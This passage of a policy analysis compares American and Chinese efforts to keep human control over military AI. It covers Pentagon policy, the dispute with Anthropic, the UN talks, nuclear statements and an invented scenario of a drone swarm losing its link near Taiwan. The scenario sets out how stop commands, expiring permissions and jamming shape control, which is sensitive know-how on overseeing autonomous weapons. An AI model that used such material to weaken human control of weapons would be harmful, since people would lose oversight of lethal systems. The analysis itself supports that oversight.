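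The order to rewrite the directive is easier to interpret, because the U.S. Army's commitment to mission command didn't change between January 2023 and June 2026, while the White House changed hands and the new administration thought the old rules were too slow. The order's instructions also don't fit the American side of the "different kind" version very well. According to a summary by Small Wars Journal (2026), the yearly reviews should ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command. If the PLA had published that requirement, analysts might well have attributed it to party control.

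Gallego's objections suggest another reason for Americans to demand reliable AI. US forces depend on other countries' permission to use their bases and airspace. If an American drone killed civilians in a host country, its government might withdraw that permission, and Gallego warned that an enemy might deliberately trigger such an accident by manipulating a system that the Pentagon had fielded too quickly. The PLA has far fewer foreign bases to lose. The United States could therefore demand reliable AI because of its alliances, even without a doctrine of commander's intent.

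Senators have tried to write stricter rules into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Xiaodon Liang, Arms Control Today, 2026) describes a draft defense bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June. The bill would require that operators be able to supervise autonomous weapons, intervene and take manual control. It would also require a database of failures and near misses, and records of how the weapons selected targets. The committee's Republican majority accepted these rules, which Democrats had largely written, but the same bill urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of such technology. The House committee's version left much more to the Pentagon, so it was uncertain whether the Senate's rules would become law.

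The Pentagon asked Congress to cut the proposed budget of its independent testing office by two-thirds, which points toward less control. Under the Senate bill, that office would have to check that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The cut could have several motives, and the services do some testing themselves. But mission command is supposed to make American officers want reliable machines, and the Pentagon proposed to spend less on checking which ones are.

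### "Any lawful use" and the dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy also reduced suppliers' control over their products. On January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to require AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Xiaodon Liang interprets the order as a sign that the Pentagon would also reconsider its own earlier restraints.

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, refused to remove safeguards from its contract that barred using its AI for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon responded in February and March with what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company.

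The Pentagon was willing to risk losing a leading AI supplier in order to decide for itself how to use the technology. It was seeking control over a company, and the dispute didn't make any AI system more reliable or easier to stop. The safeguards the Pentagon rejected would have kept people involved in decisions to fire. But the dispute doesn't prove that it wanted to build fully autonomous weapons, since it might have objected to a supplier forbidding a use even if it had never planned that use.

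Mission command doesn't explain the dispute well, because a supplier isn't a subordinate, and any military would dislike a contractor's veto over its operations. The PLA would probably object even more strongly. Chinese companies have much less freedom to refuse the party in public, so the lack of a similar dispute in China doesn't show that the PLA cares less about controlling its suppliers.

NSPM-11 turned the Pentagon's position into government policy in June. According to Small Wars Journal, officials must end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum, and can grant exceptions for no more than a year. According to legal analysis on Mondaq, the memorandum's principles will probably become contract requirements. Other suppliers now have good reason not to insist on limits like Anthropic's, whatever happens to Anthropic's contract.

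Public opinion pushed in the other direction. Just Security observes that autonomous weapons were mostly a subject for specialists until the dispute with Anthropic. At a hearing in Washington in September, critics warned that AI could choose targets faster than people could check them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Public concern may help to explain the Senate's draft rules, but not the Pentagon's policy, which moved away from what the critics wanted.

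### Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth announced on September 30, 2026 that he wanted a new military command for drones and robots. According to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), an internal memo of November 30 set October 1, 2027 as the target date for the command to begin operating. The Pentagon planned to choose its first commander by January 7. The new command needs authorization from Congress, but according to the memo, Hegseth could delegate powers he already had if Congress didn't act.

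The command would put the services' drone programs under a four-star officer. This would centralize buying, but not necessarily command in battle. The Senate's draft bill proposed a similar organization that would train forces and write doctrine, while other commands would use the drones in operations. If the Pentagon follows that model, a captain in the Pacific might receive standard drones from the new command but take orders about them from the same superiors as before.

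According to the memo, the command's purpose is building cheap unmanned systems in large numbers and "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying enemy weapons that cost more than one's own. Hegseth compared the drones to the English longbows that defeated a larger French army at Agincourt in 1415. These are arguments about production and price, so industrial policy explains the plan better than mission command does. The plan may also partly imitate China, which makes cheap drones in great numbers, but the reported memo doesn't mention China.

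Hegseth has also made it harder for officials to delay the use of weapons against enemy drones. In a memo dated November 5, he told them to record any delay or refusal of a request to use these weapons as a "risk of inaction" and to report it to a central task force. Officials must now explain a refusal, and they can avoid that paperwork by approving the request. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) links the policy to a surge of unauthorized drones over American bases.

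This is a clear preference for speed over caution. But a military that feared accidents would also allow looser rules here than for attacks on people, because shooting down a drone kills no pilot. Many counter-drone weapons also use little AI. The memo has officials in Washington watch for officers on the spot being too cautious, a kind of supervision that mission command is supposed to make unnecessary.

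### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024, at a meeting in Peru, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their militaries have very different command cultures, but both governments accepted the same principle for the weapons whose misuse would do the most damage. Fear of accidents explains the agreement better than command culture does, and a shared interest in looking responsible probably contributed.

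Both sides seem to have given up little by making the statement, because neither leader had much reason to give a machine a decision he wanted to keep for himself. The statement contained no means of verification and left open how far AI could influence the decision by analyzing warnings or proposing targets.

American legislators have disagreed about that wider question. The Senate's draft defense bill would prohibit AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but the committee didn't adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban its use in nuclear targeting. A general could therefore follow both the 2024 statement and the proposed law and still use AI to choose every target on the list he gives the president.

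### The UN decision of November 2026

The UN talks on autonomous weapons work by consensus, so any country can block a decision. In March 2026 the number of states that supported negotiating from the existing draft text rose from over 40 to over 70, according to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF). The group of experts working on the text adopted its final report by consensus on September 4, according to a UN transcript. That left a November conference in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate binding rules.

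On November 21 the conference agreed to spend up to two years developing rules, but no government has had to give up a weapon yet. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to the Reuters report in The News International, *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) explains that the compromise lets countries propose either binding or optional rules.

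In November 2025, 156 states in a UN General Assembly committee supported a resolution calling for urgent work on a binding agreement. The United States and Russia voted against it, and China abstained. The Lieber Institute's first article found no sign by March 2026 that China was about to change its stance.

Command culture doesn't seem to determine these positions, since countries with very different armies have shared them. Russia, whose army has a reputation for rigid central command rather than delegation, voted with the United States. The Japan Times (2021) reported that the United States and Japan were among the countries that blocked progress toward binding rules in 2021, so American opposition has continued under presidents of both parties. Several of the main opponents make or plan to use advanced weapons, which is a more obvious common trait.

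Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* attributes American reluctance to a wish to protect the country's technological lead and to avoid writing rules with China. Both countries stayed out of the declaration even though it concerned only responsible use. The explanation also fits the Geneva talks, because a country that thinks it is ahead would lose the most from binding limits.

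China has different incentives. It can express support for a treaty while insisting on agreed definitions first, and its five tests make agreement harder because most supporters of a ban want one much wider than those tests allow. As long as the United States and Russia openly oppose binding rules, China doesn't have to block them itself. We would learn more about what it is willing to give up if Washington and Moscow dropped their objections, because China would then have to accept limits on weapons the PLA wants or refuse them publicly.

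## Who can stop the machine, from where and over which link

Two governments can promise "human control" of the same kind of drone and build very different machines. One might give the stop command to a general 800 kilometers away and the other to a sergeant in a nearby boat, and both would keep their promise. The "different kind" version of the claim is about such choices, so its predictions should be specific enough for an engineer to build from.

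### What an engineer has to specify

| Part of control | A centralized party army would want | A mission-command force would want | What is documented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the stop command | The commander and the political commissar | The officer responsible for the mission | Neither country appears to publish this for specific weapons. |
| At what level | A senior headquarters that can also cancel a junior's stop | The unit nearest the fighting | US policy says AI must respect the chain of command, but names no level. |
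| Whether stopping needs a live link | Yes, with heavy spending to protect the link | As rarely as possible | The PLA has built backup links; US doctrine prepares to lose them. |
| What happens when the link fails | The system stops or holds its fire | The system continues within the commander's intent | Neither force appears to publish its settings. |
| What the system records, and for whom | Every order and operator action, for headquarters and political officers | Errors and target choices, for testers and investigators | A draft US Senate bill would require records of target selection. |
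| Whether answers must be politically acceptable | Yes | No | China has civilian rules on this; the Pentagon bans ideological "tuning". |

The two middle columns are inferences from how each army commands people. There is much less documented evidence, and some of it fits neither column. For example, the White House memorandum of June 2026 defines the chain of command only as a properly designated succession of individuals, which would allow the stop command to sit at company level or at the Pentagon.

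Several people may be able to stop the machine, so the engineer also has to decide whose order the software follows when they disagree. Suppose a captain stops a swarm because he sees fishing boats beneath it, but the theater headquarters wants it to continue. Headquarters can restart the drones if the software ranks orders by seniority, but the captain has a veto if only the person who gave a stop order can lift it. A centralized army would presumably rank orders by seniority. A mission-command force has more reason to give the captain the veto, though American staffs that send steering orders to ships might not want to.

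If the PLA required codes from both the commander and the commissar to start an attack, it could still let either of them stop the attack without the other. This rule would also prevent some accidents, so an American unit might adopt it with any two officers.

Whether headquarters needs a live link to stop its drones depends on their design. In the simplest design, drones continue until they receive a stop order, so an enemy can prevent headquarters from stopping them by jamming the link. Engineers can instead give the drones a permission that expires unless headquarters renews it every few minutes. Headquarters can then stop the drones without a link by letting the permission run out, but an enemy can also stop them by jamming the renewals.

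Much of the difference between the two armies could then be in how long a permission lasts. A headquarters that wanted tight control might choose ten minutes, while a force that expected to be out of contact might choose three hours. This makes the two versions of the claim harder to separate, because an army that chooses ten minutes wants a different kind of control but also gives up more capability to get it, as the "more control" version predicts.

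### A swarm loses contact near Taiwan

Suppose two fleets are shadowing each other near Taiwan and nobody has fired. One side has 40 armed drones circling near the other's ships, 60 kilometers from the ship that controls them. The drones are allowed to attack only if the other side attacks first. Then the control link fails, perhaps because of jamming or a broken radio. The scenario and its numbers are invented, and what each military would choose is an inference.

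Drones that turn back when they lose contact are the least likely to start a war by mistake, but the other side can drive them away with a jammer just when its ships most need watching. Drones that halt instead would have to circle until they ran out of fuel and fell into the sea, where the other side could collect them.

This cautious design also carries some risk of escalation. A commander who knows that jamming will send his drones home has a reason to use them before the jamming starts. Once the drones have left, he can no longer see the other fleet and may assume it is preparing to attack. If their route home passes over the other fleet, 40 drones turning at once could look like an attack.

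Drones that continue within preset limits are much harder to defeat by jamming. However, they may mistake something harmless, such as a signal flare, for an attack. Suppose each drone has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so in any hour. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, where n is the number of drones multiplied by the hours they spend without contact:

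| Length of permission | Distance each drone can fly at 150 km/h | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 25 km | 0.7% |
| 1 hour | 150 km | 3.9% |
| 3 hours | 450 km | 11.3% |

The errors probably wouldn't be independent, because every drone runs the same software. One flare might fool all 40, which would make false alarms rarer but much more dangerous. Preset limits can also go out of date. If the link fails and the two governments agree 20 minutes later to pull back, drones with a three-hour permission will follow the old policy for another 2 hours and 40 minutes.

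An engineer could reduce the danger by giving the drones separate permissions to watch and to attack. Permission to watch might last three hours, and permission to attack only ten minutes. The short limit would do little harm in a standoff, when neither side wants its drones to fire. In a war, however, the enemy could end an attack by jamming the link used to renew the permission. Either army might therefore lengthen the attack permission once fighting began, and it would have to decide who could make that change.

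In the third design, a lieutenant on a patrol boat five kilometers from the drones can override them. Radio signals in open air weaken with the square of the distance, so with the same transmitter, the lieutenant's signal reaches the drones 144 times as strong as the distant ship's. It is therefore much harder to jam. But the boat and its crew are within easy reach of the enemy, who might capture the control codes.

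The escalation risk depends on what the lieutenant can order. He may be able to see that a flare was only a flare and stop the drones. But he doesn't know what the two governments are saying to each other, and if he can also order an attack, he could start a war by himself. RAND's researchers have a similar worry, that some units could exceed their authority if the PLA adopts mission command only partly.

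A party army could solve this by letting the lieutenant stop the drones but not launch an attack. A disloyal or incompetent lieutenant could then ruin a mission but not use the drones to start a war. So an army that fears unauthorized war has good reason to let only top commanders start an attack but let many people stop one. The "different kind" version predicts that the PLA will keep the stop command at headquarters, but it doesn't account for this option. A stop command held at headquarters would also be useless here because it depends on the failed link.

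China's approach to crises may be another reason for Beijing to want central control. *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?* (Bresnick 2024) explains that in Chinese military theory, leaders can manage a crisis and even profit from it, and that PLA guidance from 2013 presented measured escalation as useful for political goals. A leader who wants to raise and lower the pressure on an opponent needs forces that respond to him. Drones that continue by themselves when jammed no longer respond to him, while drones that turn back let the opponent decide when the pressure ends. He therefore has a strong reason to spend money on better links, even if he trusts his officers completely.

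Bresnick also reviewed more than 50 Chinese academic articles on AI and future war. Most of the writers feared that faster operations and decisions by machines could make a conflict spiral out of control. The articles aren't official guidance, and Bresnick saw no sign that Beijing would soon change how it manages crises. But the articles suggest that some Chinese experts would see the danger in a three-hour permission to attack.

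American commanders in the same standoff would have many of the same worries. A president who wanted to avoid war would probably also insist that permission to attack expire quickly, regardless of the doctrine on initiative. The two armies' designs might therefore be most alike in a crisis and differ more once a war had started, when losing 40 drones to a jammer would matter more than one mistaken shot.

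### Chatbots that criticized the party

When an AI produces text, a party may also want to control what it says. The two chatbots that Tencent shut down in 2017, BabyQ and Microsoft's XiaoBing, had been running on its messaging app QQ since March. *Chinese chatbots deleted after criticising the ruling Communist Party* (Oppenheim, 2017) reports that BabyQ made its remark about corruption in reply to a user who had typed "Long Live the Communist Party". According to *Uh Oh* (Darrow, 2017), XiaoBing said its "China dream", a phrase Xi uses for national revival, was to go to America.

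Tencent said only that other companies provided the service and that it would return "after improvements", in a statement quoted in Radio Free Asia's *China's Tencent Takes Down Chatbot After it Criticizes the Ruling Party*.

The chatbots were governable and fairly reliable, in the sense that they replied fluently to whatever people typed. But they lacked political reliability, which for software means giving answers the party can accept. An army could want political reliability from a language model that drafts reports or advises commanders.

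China has since written political reliability into its civilian rules. Article Four of its regulations on generative AI requires AI services to uphold "socialist core values", and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How China’s PLA Could Use Tech Like ChatGPT* lists this rule among the obstacles to military use. A national standard, SAMR's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), took effect in November 2025 and sets requirements for training data and models.

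Under the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), government offices doing general tasks, such as drafting documents, should use only models that companies have registered with the internet regulator. They must also control what users type and what the models produce. County governments should normally use the models of the government above them instead of setting up their own. If the PLA did the same, a brigade would depend on a model that its superiors had chosen and could change.

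But the guidelines cover civilian offices, and the generative AI regulations cover services offered to the public. No equivalent PLA rule appears to be public. The closest evidence is a paper by researchers at a university of the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force that, like the PLA, answers to the Central Military Commission. *Review of Military Applications of Foundation Model Technology* (Gao, Shen et al., 2024) recommends regular checks on whether a military model's output is safe and what leanings it shows. It also recommends aligning the model's values, making its training data traceable and running it on an isolated network.

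This could describe a political test, but Gao and colleagues don't define an acceptable leaning. They emphasize the dangers of leaked secrets, invented facts and misled decision-makers, and they describe alignment in terms familiar to Western engineers, as making a model helpful, honest and harmless. They also want to use commanders' ratings to improve models. PLA Daily later warned that this kind of feedback could teach a model to flatter its users.

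The models the PLA has used so far don't suggest that it applies a strict political test. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes*, a 2025 study of AI in Chinese military intelligence, describes a model that researchers from the PLA's Academy of Military Science and other institutions built on Meta's Llama. An army that put political reliability first would be unlikely to start with an American model, although further training could change its answers. Researchers at a Chinese police university, meanwhile, warned that careless use of ChatGPT could undermine the party's ideological leadership of intelligence work.

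The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reports that the PLA also uses Chinese civilian models. Developers have to satisfy the civilian rules before offering these models to the public, so the PLA may get politically trained models without asking for them. Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, argues that Chinese military AI must itself meet political requirements. But Mayer infers this from a PLA textbook's statement of the party's claim to absolute leadership, and doesn't identify a system that has had to meet such requirements.

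Recorded Future warns that models built to fit party ideology could make intelligence analysis less objective. For example, if an officer asked how hard Taiwan's population would resist a landing, a model that had learned to describe the Taiwanese as eager for unification could dangerously underestimate the resistance. If the PLA knowingly accepted such errors to keep its models politically reliable, this would be good evidence of a demand for controllable AI that comes from party control, but nobody has shown that the PLA does this.

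The Pentagon has political requirements of its own. In a January 2026 memo quoted in R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, Hegseth banned models with ideological "tuning" that makes their answers less truthful, and named diversity programs as his concern. He ordered officials to create tests of objectivity within 90 days and make them a primary criterion for buying AI. The White House memorandum of June also forbids building ideological bias into national security AI.

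These orders call for truthful answers, whereas China's civilian rules call for answers that fit official values. Someone in the Pentagon still has to decide which answers count as objective, and that person's politics could affect the result. Political tests of AI are therefore not unique to a party army, though in this comparison tests of loyalty to a ruling party probably are.

### Safety tools and surveillance tools

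American and Chinese engineers could work together on some forms of control even if their armies command differently. One way to identify these forms of control is to ask whether they would still be useful if every officer were loyal.

A better way to test how a swarm behaves under jamming would clearly help any army that has one. Some American methods may become public, because the White House memorandum orders agencies to develop standard testing methods and allows for publication where appropriate. It also calls for research on robustness, which it defines as continuing to work under varied conditions, including those a system wasn't built for.

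Failure detection and secure shutdown are also useful under either command system. Software that detects sensor data unlike anything in its tests could withdraw a drone's permission to attack, regardless of who commands it. A drone has to check that a stop order is genuine, because the enemy could forge one, and it can check a general's digital signature in the same way as a sergeant's.

Sharing these tools can make the other country's weapons more effective by making them more reliable. Details of a shutdown system could also help an enemy attack it. China and the United States would therefore find it easier to share test methods and general designs than test results or code.

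Records are useful for both safety and surveillance. Suppose a log shows that an operator took 40 seconds to approve a target and refused the next two. An engineer might conclude that the screen was confusing, while a political officer might conclude that the operator was unreliable. If operators know that the political officer reads the log, they may approve targets faster and report fewer near misses, which would make the system less safe.

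Engineers could store the machine's data separately from the operator's identity and let investigators connect them only after an accident. American researchers could share such a design, but they couldn't stop the PLA from connecting the records every day. Software that scores officers on their private internet use doesn't make weapons safer, so cooperation on AI safety doesn't need to include it.

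### The Brookings paper and the Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). In September, shortly before the two leaders were due to meet in Washington, Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* set out proposals by the American scholar Melanie Sisson of Brookings and the Chinese scholar Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University for what such talks could cover. Both had taken part in an unofficial dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019.

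AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) summarizes proposals by Sisson and Jiang. Sisson wants only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. An autonomous system might malfunction or exceed its instructions, and the victim might not be able to tell whether its rival had ordered the attack. Jiang would forbid AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. This builds on the leaders' 2024 statement. He also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries don't use the term for different degrees of autonomy.

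Neither author asks the PLA or the US military to change how it commands. Sisson's rule requires a human to start the attack but, as summarized here, doesn't specify that person's rank. The PLA could reserve the decision for the Central Military Commission while the United States delegated it to a cyber commander, and both would comply. This flexibility makes the rule easier to accept, but the rule leaves out most of what an engineer would need to know.

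A shared definition could fill some of those gaps, but the two sides were not close to one in 2025. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has produced parallel American and Chinese glossaries of AI terms. Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) found that the Chinese experts had begun to spell out "meaningful human control", while the American terminology left it out. US policy uses "appropriate levels of human judgment" instead.

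China's command culture is a more serious problem for the hotline. Carla Freeman, a China scholar at Johns Hopkins University quoted by AsiaOne, argues that the Chinese hierarchy keeps junior officers from taking the initiative with their American counterparts. Nobody wants to respond until the top leadership has decided what to say, which may take days. In the swarm example, even a three-hour permission would have expired by then. A Chinese lieutenant might stop the drones within a minute and still be unable to tell the American ship that the drones had approached by mistake. Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues nevertheless advise Washington to keep its crisis channels with Chinese military leaders open, in case PLA units act without permission.

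Neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals by mid-September, but the two leaders reached a vaguer understanding in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) includes a fuller quotation, in which Bessent limited the ban on autonomy to "major military actions". Neither side has explained how the understanding will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

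This leaves open how to treat the 40 drones, which could either watch a fleet or sink one of its ships. Watching may not count as a major military action, but sinking a ship would. The governments could agree on a narrower rule, such as requiring armed drones that lose contact during a standoff to hold their fire and turn away from the other side's ships. Neither government would have to reveal who holds its stop command. They couldn't inspect each other's software, but the ships' crews could see on radar whether the drones turned away.
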